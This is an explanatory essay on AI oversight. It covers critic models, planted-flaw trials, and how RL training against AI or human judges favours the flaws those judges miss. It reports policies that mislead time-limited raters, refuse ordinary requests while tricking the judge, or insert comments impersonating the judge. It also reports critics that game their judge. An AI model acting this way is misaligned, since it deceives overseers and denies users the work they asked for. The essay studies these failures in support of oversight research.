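CriticGPT had to both propose possible errors and decide which to report. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, which separates these jobs when checking mathematical solutions.

A *proposer* looks for errors in the whole solution, then splits it into parts and examines each part with the full solution still in view. Its job is to miss as little as possible, even if many of its proposals are wrong. A *validator* takes one proposed error at a time and classes it as imaginary, minor, or substantial enough to invalidate the solution. It does this 16 times for each error. A solution's score is the largest share of "substantial" votes that any one error receives:

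score = max over proposed errors e of P(the validator calls e substantial)

OSVerify rejects the solution if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

The design assumes that confirming an error is easier than finding one, for models as well as people. To test this, the researchers used a fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate a checker facing problems beyond its ability. On research-level mathematics, the model's votes scored 0.68 at separating good solutions from bad ones and 0.90 at separating real errors from false ones among individual proposed errors, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two scores aren't fully comparable, since a stronger model supplied the correct labels for the proposed errors and some proposals may have been easy to dismiss. Still, the difference is large, as the optimists' reply predicts.

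The researchers then compared OSVerify with voting, in which the same model judges the whole solution 16 times. They set each method's threshold so that it rejected at most 5% of valid solutions and measured how many invalid ones it rejected.

| Invalid solutions rejected | Putnam competition | Hard2Verify | First Proof (research level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
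| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

More votes on whole solutions didn't close the gap. On the First Proof problems, the voting method did no better with 64 votes than with 16. Training the validator helped on two of the benchmarks but not on Hard2Verify. The untrained validator already confirmed nearly everything the proposer found there, so only a better search for flaws could improve the results.

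With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI mathematics preprints it checked. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own model had overlooked. The preprints' main conclusions survived revision. This is a very good example for optimists about critic-assisted checking, but it doesn't show how many other mistakes the system missed.

### When a model recognises a flaw but doesn't explain it

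A model might detect that an answer is bad without being able, or trained, to say why. Saunders and colleagues proposed a way to measure this. They trained the model to act as a *discriminator*, which outputs only the probability that an answer has a flaw. Then they took two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. One was to keep the answer that the discriminator scored as less likely to be flawed. The other was to have the model write a critique of each answer, have a person judge how valid and severe the critiques were, and keep the answer that came off better. If Q_D and Q_C are the average quality of the answers chosen in these two ways, then

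discriminator–critique gap = Q_D − Q_C.

A positive gap suggests that the model has information about flaws that its critiques leave out. The researchers found a positive gap for summaries and a logic puzzle, and a negative gap for addition and reading-comprehension questions. A negative gap is possible because a person checks the critic's claims, while the discriminator relies on its own score. For summaries, larger models had about the same gap as smaller ones.

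Leike found it encouraging that the gap was small. He wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that his team had since struggled to produce a clean example of a model withholding what it knew, even on code they had prepared for the purpose. He argued that if the problem were widespread, it should be easier to demonstrate. But he worried that the gap wasn't shrinking.

The measured gap is hard to interpret. A discriminator can inflate it by scoring well on cues that aren't flaws, such as a careless contributor's writing style, or shrink it by failing to use information the model has. In the 10% of cases where McAleese and colleagues' best discriminator was most confidently wrong about whether someone had tampered with the code, their critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

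For hidden flaws, the bigger problem is that a small gap between the discriminator and the critic may only mean that both miss the same things. If no programmer knows about a certain kind of security hole, people will label code containing it as safe, and a discriminator trained on their labels will learn to do the same. Saunders and colleagues point out that a critic could do better because it might describe the hole, which people could then confirm. This is a good reason to prefer critics to discriminators. But if the critic doesn't recognise the hole either, the gap is zero even though the flaw is still there.

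### Testing critics with altered answers

To measure whether a critic helps, researchers need realistic tasks that are too hard for unassisted people but have known right answers, and these requirements conflict. In his 2023 talk, Leike recommended avoiding the conflict with a randomised trial in which the flaws are introduced deliberately. Researchers take a real response to a real request, and a person or a model adds a subtle flaw to a copy of the response. Researchers can discard any flaw that people find easily. Each evaluator sees either the original or the altered version, chosen at random, and tries to tell which it is or, better, to find the flaw. Some evaluators have a critic's help, and if that help is useful, they should find more of the flaws than those without it.

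The trial requires knowing only that the altered response is worse than the original, not whether the original is perfect, so it can be used on work that no expert can fully judge. But since the original may be flawed, the trial alone can't show whether an evaluator who objects to it has raised a false alarm or found a real mistake.

Members of the audience objected that an evaluator might detect the alteration instead of the flaw. Leike agreed that this was a risk, especially when the same model inserts the flaws and looks for them. He wanted the model that inserts flaws to be as strong as the critic, ideally the same model, so that the critic has the knowledge to find them. But such a critic may also recognise the sort of thing it would write when asked to insert a flaw. Another questioner asked whether the deliberately misleading summaries in the 2022 results had less subtle flaws than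 the model's ordinary summaries. Leike conceded that people may have introduced flaws that weren't difficult to find.

McAleese and colleagues found that inserted bugs in code were more severe than natural ones and harder for people to catch. This only seems to answer the objection, because their natural bugs were ones that a rater had already caught, which leaves out every natural bug that raters had overlooked. Their results also show that training on inserted bugs can narrow the range of errors a critic reports. Before they added a search procedure that favoured longer critiques, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

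Litvak raises the related problem that nobody knows how the errors planted in the psychology papers compare with those in real papers. Flaws that training has selected are even harder to catch. A contractor who checks a bug against three critiques applies much less selection pressure than training does. Training a critic to win against the policy, as in debate, is one way to make the critic keep up with the policy.

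### When the critic reports nothing

A critic provides something to check only when it reports a flaw. In OSVerify, if the proposer suggests no errors in a solution, the solution gets a score of zero and passes. The validator, the more reliable half of the system, never examines it.

Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, gives two examples of how misleading it can be when a check finds no errors. Both examples favour OSVerify, which Liu helped develop. In the first, Liu and two other mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Twelve rounds of checking with Claude and GPT models found no error in an early draft. OSVerify then found one that affected three places in the paper, and suggested fixes. In the second, OSVerify found a major error in a proof drafted by GPT-6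 Pro, and GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof. Three more AI reviews found nothing wrong with the repaired version, but OSVerify found another error that broke the proof.

Twelve reviews that find no flaws are weaker evidence than they seem, because similar models with similar instructions are likely to share blind spots. The same caution applies when OSVerify passes a paper.

It is hard to know when to stop running a critic, because later runs find fewer flaws but can raise just as many false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 programs contain a serious flaw. Each run of the critic catches 70% of the remaining flaws and raises false alarms about 90 of the sound programs. The first run finds 70 flaws, the second 21 and the third about 6, which leaves roughly 3. If a rater takes half an hour to check each report, finding a flaw takes about 1.1 hours of checking on the first run and 7.6 hours on the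 third. One reasonable rule is to stop when the time needed to find the next flaw is worth more than preventing the harm that flaw would do.

Suppose instead that the critic can't recognise 20 of the 100 flaws, and that each run catches 87.5% of the remaining flaws it can recognise. The first run again finds 70. The second finds about 9 and the third about 1, so new reports stop sooner than before, but the 20 flaws the critic can't recognise remain. Someone who saw only the reports would think this set of programs was the cleaner one.

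Researchers can partly measure a critic's blind spots by adding known flaws to the programs and counting how many it catches, but only for the kinds of flaw they think to add. They can also pool reports from several different critics, which helped a great deal in Litvak's test, though pooling can't reveal a flaw that all of them miss.

### The cost of false alarms

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims caught more bugs but also contained more invented ones, and they didn't know what balance would produce the best training data. Each invented bug takes time to check. If the rater wrongly accepts it, good work loses reward, and if a critic consistently makes the same false complaint, the policy learns to avoid something that wasn't wrong.

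Critics can also influence raters who are trying to judge for themselves. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people read the same AI critique of a paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people can't establish much, but it is reasonable to worry that a shared critique makes ratings more alike. If every rater starts from the same critique, adding raters does less to correct its mistakes.

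How many false alarms to accept depends on what happens to the work afterwards. Nie and colleagues had scientific discovery in mind, where correct solutions are rare and an expert reads everything that passes. They therefore limit how often the system rejects a valid solution, and try to reject as many invalid ones as possible within that limit. If p is the share of solutions that are valid, r the share of invalid ones rejected and f the share of valid ones rejected, the number of solutions an expert reads for each valid one found is

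1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f)).

Suppose 2% of solutions are valid. With no screening, an expert reads 50 solutions for each valid one. Voting would reduce this to about 34 and OSVerify to about 23, at the rates measured on the First Proof problems and with f at 5%. Even with OSVerify, 22 of those 23 solutions are wrong, so screening works only if the expert can recognise them.

It makes sense to accept many more false alarms when code will train the next model and nobody competent to judge it will read it afterwards. Rejecting good code means it has to be rewritten, but passing bad code could do far more harm. Lowering the threshold in OSVerify would raise more false alarms and catch more of the errors that the validator was unsure about. But at any positive threshold, OSVerify cannot reject a solution in which the proposer found nothing to question.

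## How training against a judge favours the flaws it misses

Training against a judge can make the flaws it misses more common, because training reinforces whatever the judge accepts. Antibiotics produce resistant bacteria in much the same way, by killing the susceptible ones and leaving the survivors to multiply. A critic that only reviews a finished set of programs leaves in place any flaws it can't recognise, but doesn't make them more common. Researchers call it *judge hacking* when a policy earns approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task well, whether or not the policy intends to deceive.

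### A worked example

Suppose 70% of a policy's outputs are correct, 25% have an obvious flaw and 5% have a hidden flaw. The judge accepts 80% of the correct outputs, 10% of the obviously flawed ones and 90% of those with a hidden flaw, perhaps because the hidden flaw makes an output look more complete. Each round of training multiplies the share of each kind by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%. In the first round the products are 0.56, 0.025 and 0.045, which total 0.63, so the correct share becomes 0.56/0.63, or 89%.

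| Rounds of training | Correct | Obvious flaw | Hidden flaw | Judge's acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 63.0% |
| 1 | 88.9% | 4.0% | 7.1% | 77.9% |
| 2 | 91.2% | 0.5% | 8.2% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 81.2% | 0.0% | 18.8% | 81.9% |
| 23 | 48.3% | 0.0% | 51.7% | 85.2% |
| 40 | 11.2% | 0.0% | 88.8% | 88.9% |

For two rounds, training does what its designers want, because it removes the obvious flaws. After that, almost everything left is either correct or has a hidden flaw, and the judge slightly prefers the hidden flaw. After n rounds,

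hidden share / correct share = (0.05 / 0.70) × (0.90 / 0.80)ⁿ = 1.125ⁿ / 14,

which first exceeds 1 at n = 23. The judge's acceptance rate rises the whole time, so a developer who watched only that number would see steady progress.

This judge gives the right verdict on 79% of the starting outputs, but a more accurate judge would not necessarily be safer. A judge that accepts 95% of correct outputs, 2% of those with obvious flaws and 99% of those with hidden flaws is right 91% of the time at the start, yet the share of correct outputs falls below half after 64 rounds. A judge that accepts 60%, 10% and 50% of the same three groups is right only 67% of the time at the start, but the correct share reaches 99% after ten rounds and keeps rising. The long-run result depends on whether the judge accepts correct work more often than it accepts the most convincing kind of flawed work. Average accuracy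 measured before training is a poor guide to this, because hidden flaws are still rare at that point.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) also treats training on unreliable verdicts as a form of natural selection. Its prediction depends on J, the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts minus the share of incorrect outputs that it accepts. If J is positive, the paper predicts that incorrect outputs will die out and that the judge's errors will mostly just slow training. This assumes that the errors are random, so that every incorrect output has the same chance of acceptance. In the worked example, that chance varies. J starts at 0.57, but after two rounds the judge accepts 85% of the incorrect outputs that remain. J has then dropped to about −0.05, and the share of correct outputs starts to fall.

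The example simplifies real training by keeping the judge and the three kinds of output fixed. A real policy can learn to do the task better or develop flaws that were absent at the start. The example also treats every problem as equally hard and every output as either correct or flawed, although a real policy can give a correct answer and add a trick that raises the judge's score. Finally, the example overstates the danger of rare flaws. A hidden flaw that starts at 0.5% of outputs instead of 5% still becomes more common than correct work, after 42 rounds instead of 23. In real training, the policy produces a limited number of outputs, and a flaw that never appears among them is never rewarded.

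### Which flaws spread in real training

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested something close to this model. They trained a small policy on mathematics problems with various AI judges and looked for 14 known kinds of answer that some judges accept even though they contain no solution. Before training, they measured how often the policy produced each kind and how often the judge accepted it, and multiplied the two. The product predicted which kind would spread first in all 12 main runs where any of them spread. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted it in only six.

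A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate, and the model it was built from was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. In six runs, a second kind of empty answer spread later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first kind. So how common a flaw is matters a great deal early on, and how often the judge accepts it matters more later, as in the worked example.

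The result also depended heavily on the policy's starting mix of answers. The unmodified policy produced only 19 empty answers in 174,760 attempts and never exploited the judge within the 300 steps of training. Lyu and colleagues had to add empty answers to the policy's earlier training data to get the effect. They were predicting which flaw training would favour once several were available, and their results don't establish that a policy would have found one unaided.

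In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained a policy to do arithmetic using checkers with deliberate errors. One checker accepted any answer within a set margin of the right number, and the policy stopped improving well short of its potential. The researchers then removed one side of the margin, so that the wrong answers the checker accepted were either all too high or all too low. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse results, apparently because it pushed the policy's errors in one direction.

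Some errors do little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training on real software tests that let some faulty programs through. Close to half of the wrongly given reward went to programs with real bugs, but wrong programs did not become more common. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage depends less on how often a judge errs than on whether the policy can find an error and repeat it. The policy probably can't reuse a gap in one programming problem's tests on the next problem. Accuracy still matters, though. In one study the review covers, judges with at most 81% accuracy left the policy worse than it started, and judges with at least 92% improved it.

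### Time-limited human raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this effect with people, described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models with about seven billion parameters, small for the time, on two tasks. In the first, the model read a question about a long story, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a contest-style problem.

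For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models of human judgement, one trained on people's verdicts about similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they observed that raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset.

The researchers then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, without saying which was which. The 35 people who rated the story answers had three minutes for each, and the ten students who rated programs had ten minutes and could run the code.

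| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in raters' approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved. With the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance at choosing between the two answers. The students put in no less effort, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. These programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and incorrect programs often passed all of them. When Wen and colleagues trained on the true answers instead, accuracy rose and the model misled people far less often.

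The story results now look much weaker as evidence about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the policy saw only the opening of each story, which wasn't enough to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The reward model saw none of the story. A policy in this position can't learn to be right, so training can only make it more convincing. When they reran the general-reward version with the full stories, a newer model and written-out reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

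Wen and colleagues' reply appears in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They say that many developers have to cut long inputs short, and that they kept the story from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check long texts. Keeping the story from the reward model is a reasonable way to represent hurried raters, but it doesn't explain why the policy should have to guess.

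The critique is also incomplete, because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests with people. When they cut the stories short again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the missing text may not fully explain the original result. They also didn't retrain on the programming task, where the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. The programming result is therefore the better evidence that training can make errors harder for people to spot, although the reward there was an unusually crude judge.

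### Judges that reason before they score

By 2026, much of this research used AI judges, which are practical to run on every output during training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a judge that writes out its reasoning first is harder to exploit than one that gives a score immediately. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for the ground truth. They trained smaller judges to imitate its 0-to-9 scores, then used those judges to supply the reward for three different policies.

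Every policy trained against a judge that didn't reason ended up exploiting it. The training judge's scores climbed towards 9, while the large model's scores rose for a time and then fell. Bigger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the biggest, with 14 billion parameters, didn't prevent the fall. Neither did the standard penalty for moving too far from the starting policy.

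Training against the reasoning judges seemed to go much better. Scores from the large model rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. But in all 100 outputs that the researchers inspected from one of these policies, it declined an ordinary request and added text that led the judge to treat the refusal as the right response. The researchers rewrote the large model's instructions to warn against this trick, but the trick still worked. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. In a creative-writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 chose this policy's outputs over a much stronger model's about 90% of the time.

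Ordinary tests of the judges would not have predicted these results. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the large model, the best reasoning judge scored 89 and the biggest non-reasoning judge 88, but training against them produced quite different behaviour.

Training against a better judge led the policy to a flaw that even the AI judge standing in for the ground truth missed. Yet anyone who reads one of these outputs can see that it fails to do what the user asked. The study by Liu and colleagues is therefore mainly a warning against using one AI judge to confirm the verdicts of another. It is weaker evidence on whether people could keep up with a policy trained on their own judgements.

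### A model that judges its own answers

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied self-play on school mathematics problems. A model wrote several answers to each problem, judged them itself and trained on the difference between those it accepted and those it rejected. The judge never saw the right answers, which Zhou kept back to measure real accuracy.

In the main experiment, the model had to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. After two iterations of self-play, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%. Most of the final gap of about 74 points between acceptance and accuracy existed before training, because the untrained model already accepted 65% of its wrong answers. Training raised that share to 91%. In a control run that based the reward on the correct answers, accuracy improved by about three points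 and the gap barely changed.

Other judges also accepted more of the wrong answers after self-play. For a larger model from the same family, the share rose from 57% to 77%. Zhou then combined judges from three different companies and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. This panel's share rose from 44% to 55%. When the panel was used as the reward, the rise was larger, from 41% to 73%. Pooling AI reviewers had helped a lot with the planted errors in psychology papers, but no model was being trained against those reviewers. In self-play, training could favour whichever errors all three judges missed.

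Zhou found that the judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. It accepted 1.2% of them, down from 72% when it was told to recompute the answer as part of its check. The judge could already solve about 93% of these problems, and the fix is useful only for a judge that can do the whole task itself. On programming problems, answering first helped the larger judges but slightly hurt the smallest, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

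Separate judges can fail in the same way. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested 12 pairings of small policies and judges on similar problems. The judges came to accept more answers in all 11 pairings where acceptance was recorded, but accuracy on new problems never rose by more than about four points. In one pairing, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. The judges could miss simple errors. One accepted solution was correct until the last step, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

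When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy improved by 5.4 points, so the judges had held it back. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even then, so we can't attribute its flat accuracy to the judges. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were also fooled less by the end. That supports investing in better judges, even though the best one still accepted about half of the wrong answers late in training.

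### Stopping early

The simplest response is to train less. In the worked example, a developer who stops after two rounds gets nearly all the benefit and little of the harm. Policies trained against Liu and colleagues' non-reasoning judges also improved before they got worse.

It is hard to know when to stop training, because the judge's approval keeps rising after the quality of the work has started to fall. A developer could have experts examine a sample of outputs at each stage. In the worked example, the correct share is 91% after two rounds and 81% after ten, and a sample of 200 outputs from each stage would usually be enough to show the decline. This works if the experts can see the flaw that the training judge misses. If they miss it too, their approval will also keep rising as quality falls.

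Stopping early also produces a better model only if training improves the model at first. In Zhou's main experiment accuracy was flat throughout, and in Wang's pairings the gains were too small to distinguish from noise. In both cases, stopping early would have limited the damage without giving the developer a better model.

### Changing the judge

Developers can also update the judge as they discover new flaws. Suppose that after ten rounds of the worked example, they retrain the judge to accept only 40% of outputs with the hidden flaw. The ratio of outputs with the hidden flaw to correct outputs then halves each round, and after three more rounds 97% of the outputs are correct.

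Correcting the judge works well when someone can identify the flaw. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers retrained a judge on the meaningless answers that had fooled it. The average number of such answers accepted during training fell from 655 to 42, and the retraining prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. But a new search found other answers that the retrained judges still accepted between about 9% and 31% of the time. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the kind of empty answer that had spread first, another kind took its place in two runs, only 10 and 20 steps later than the original.

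Another option is to use a perfect checker occasionally. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using one at every tenth step was enough when the faulty checker had only stalled progress. When the faulty checker had caused the policy's performance to collapse, they needed the perfect checker at every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the behaviour the faulty checker rewarded, but learned to combine it with correct answers. Many tasks have no perfect checker, so some researchers add an opponent that criticises the policy's answers before the judge decides, as in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026).

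Updating the judge helps only with flaws that somebody has noticed. It can keep the policy's work mostly sound if developers find flaws faster than training spreads new ones. None of these experiments ran long enough, or used capable enough policies, to show whether this would keep working.

### When the truth is the easiest way to convince

The most important reply is that correct work is often also the most convincing. If the judge in the worked example accepted 95% of correct outputs and 90% of outputs with hidden flaws, training would slowly eliminate the flaws. Training can therefore remove flaws that the judge usually misses, as long as the judge accepts correct work more often.

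Chandna and colleagues' rerun supports this. Once the policy could read the stories, being right was a good way to earn reward, and training made it right more often. Zhou's results point the same way. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy started at 76–88%, and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and real accuracy was only 9–13 points after self-play. Part of this is arithmetic, because a judge can't wrongly accept more answers than are wrong:

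acceptance rate − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy.

If a policy is right 88% of the time, the gap can be at most 12 points. This limits the number of undetected errors but not how much harm each one does. Even in the low-accuracy setting, judge hacking appeared in only three of five runs when Zhou repeated the self-play with a model from another company.

The reply is weakest on hard tasks. In their main runs, Lyu and colleagues observed exploitation only on problems that the policy rarely solved. In their training method, the policy writes eight answers to a problem, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. On an easy problem, most of the answers earn a reward, so an empty answer that fools the judge is reinforced only slightly. On a hard problem, it may be the only answer the judge accepts. An accepted empty answer had about 2.6 times as much influence on the policy on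 hard problems as on easy ones.

The "hard" problems here are hard for a very small model, and a stronger policy would solve most of them honestly. But developers will also give stronger policies harder work, including research, and when tasks are at the edge of what a policy can do, correct work is scarce at the start of training.

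## Whether an opposing model helps a weaker judge keep up

A lone judge is easy to exploit because no other model is trained to find the flaws it misses. Debate adds a model that is rewarded for finding those flaws and convincing the judge of them. CriticGPT was trained on bugs that contractors had inserted, whereas the critic in debate trains on the policy's current outputs, so the critic and the policy can improve together.

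### The rules of the game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a method for questions that people can't judge directly. Two debaters see a question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. One debater's gain is the other's loss. Both can be copies of one model, which learns by playing against itself, as the strongest Go programs did. Nobody assigns them sides, so neither has to lie, and they may give the same answer.

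In one example, two debaters are asked where to go on holiday, and one says Alaska while the other says Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument, in which each debater has picked the most damaging reply available, and never sees a full comparison of the two places. A debater who abandons that line, for instance by switching to Hawaii, loses.

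The method depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The opponent can choose which part of a false story to attack.

Counting prime numbers shows how this could work for a judge who can't do the task. Suppose a debater claims that there are 78,499 primes below one million, which is one too many. The debater must also say how many are below 500,000 and how many are above. These two counts must add up to 78,499, so at least one is false, and the opponent says which. The two repeat this on that half of the range. After about 20 splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

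Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains both NP and coNP. So in principle debate can establish that a piece of work has no flaws, even when no short proof of that exists. The guarantee fails if the opponent can't tell which part of a false claim is wrong.

They also described several ways that debate could fail in practice. A much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent can't refute, which is one reason to use copies of the same model. Training could alternate between honesty and lying, because two honest debaters might forget how to expose lies, and then lying would start to win again. Judges might side with whatever they already believe.

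In the researchers' own small experiment, a judge that saw six random pixels of a handwritten digit named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. The researchers then had an honest debater and a liar, who could both see the whole image, take turns revealing pixels. The judge sided with the honest debater 88.9% of the time when the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time when it didn't. This was an easy case for the honest debater, since neither side could lie about what a pixel looked like.

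Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tested debate between language models on questions about long texts. Judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with the same debaters before self-play. Training a lone advocate to be more persuasive produced no such gain. But judges did about as well with two opposing advocates who couldn't read each other's arguments, so refutation may not explain the gain. The researchers also assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate improves the answers a model chooses itself.

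### A training experiment with a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an opposing model helps a weaker judge keep up in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the verdicts.) Their policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and their judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The tasks were competition mathematics problems, and in the debate runs the researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook the judge.

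Debate training worked like this:

1. The policy reasons privately and writes a solution.
2. A copy of the same model, acting as the critic, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The policy's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the share against. If six of the eight votes favour the policy, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

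| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy falls |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stays near its peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). That percentage is fairly uncertain because the top figure comes from a single training run. The researchers also acknowledge that their statistics are overconfident because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent.

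More importantly, training past the peak reduced accuracy much less with a critic, so it mattered less that a developer can't tell when to stop.

Without a critic, the policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the absent critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the policy didn't show this behavior late in training, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

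Two simpler remedies failed. The policy learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions side by side. When the policy had to write its solution in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. A critique alone protected the weakened judge less well than the normal one. Letting the policy answer the critique had made no difference with the normal judge, but it raised the weakened judge's accuracy almost to that of the normal judge with a critic. So a second turn of argument can partly make up for a weaker judge, at least on these problems.

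### When the critic hacks the judge

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a length limit, its critiques kept getting longer, and it won on almost every problem. According to a companion post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, accuracy then collapsed. The published results depend on limiting the critic's visible text to 50, 100 or 150 words. The team thinks debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters.

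Even with the limits, the critic used bold type and capital letters and complained about trivial ambiguities. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and it often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because its reward depended only on persuading the judge that the policy was wrong. The 150-word limit may also leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

The team argues that the critic's honesty matters little, because after training a developer keeps only the policy's first answer and discards everything else. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues the case as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. In their view, the critic succeeds if that pressure improves the policy's solutions.

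A smaller experiment from July 2026, which the DeepMind team discusses as concurrent work, provides some evidence for this. It also used mathematics problems, with a 30-billion-parameter policy and an 8-billion-parameter judge. During debate training, the policy's solutions became more accurate and surpassed those of a policy trained against the judge alone. But the judge got worse, rejecting more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In the longer version of the debate, where the critic had the last word, it would first agree with the solution and then attack it in its final turn.

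A policy can improve while its judge becomes less accurate, because training depends on how the judge treats correct work relative to flawed work. Suppose that 80% of a policy's solutions are correct, and that the judge accepts 90% of the correct solutions and 70% of the flawed ones. Its verdicts are right 78% of the time. A harsh critic then persuades the judge to accept only 40% of the correct solutions and 10% of the flawed ones, so its verdicts are right only 50% of the time. Correct solutions are now four times as likely as flawed ones to be rewarded, up from 1.3 times, so training favours them more strongly. If the critic persuades the judge to reject every solution, correct and flawed work receive the same reward and the policy can't learn from it.

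The defence-attorney argument holds until the critic's tricks work equally well against every solution, which is roughly what happened in DeepMind's runs without word limits. The July experiment is only weak evidence that debate avoids this failure. Its main results come from one random seed, and the policy could already solve most of the problems, so the researchers had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement.

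A further DeepMind test suggests that the judge is part of the problem. The researchers gave the critic the true verdicts during training. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well, but when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic could often tell whether a solution was right but had trouble convincing the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge was either too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to persuade.

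### Whether the critic needs training

Training the critic is expensive and makes judge hacking more likely, so a fixed critic would be preferable if it were enough. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, fixed critics did no better than no critic. However, a study by Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on scalable oversight, suggests that a fixed critic can help.

The study simulates training by selecting from sampled outputs, which is easier to control than real training. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker model scored the results. Picking the highest-scoring solution out of 10 or 20 represents training the policy, and picking the most damaging critique represents training the critic. This takes about 52,500 model calls per problem, so the study covers only 28 problems.

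On programming problems, selecting solutions only for the judge's approval made them less accurate. Adding a critique reversed this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Both also helped on grid puzzles, where selection had already raised accuracy without a critic. On formal proofs, a critique reduced judge hacking, but a rebuttal lowered accuracy, and giving the policy more room to think worked better than debate. Across all three problem types, selecting stronger critiques made no measurable difference on average.

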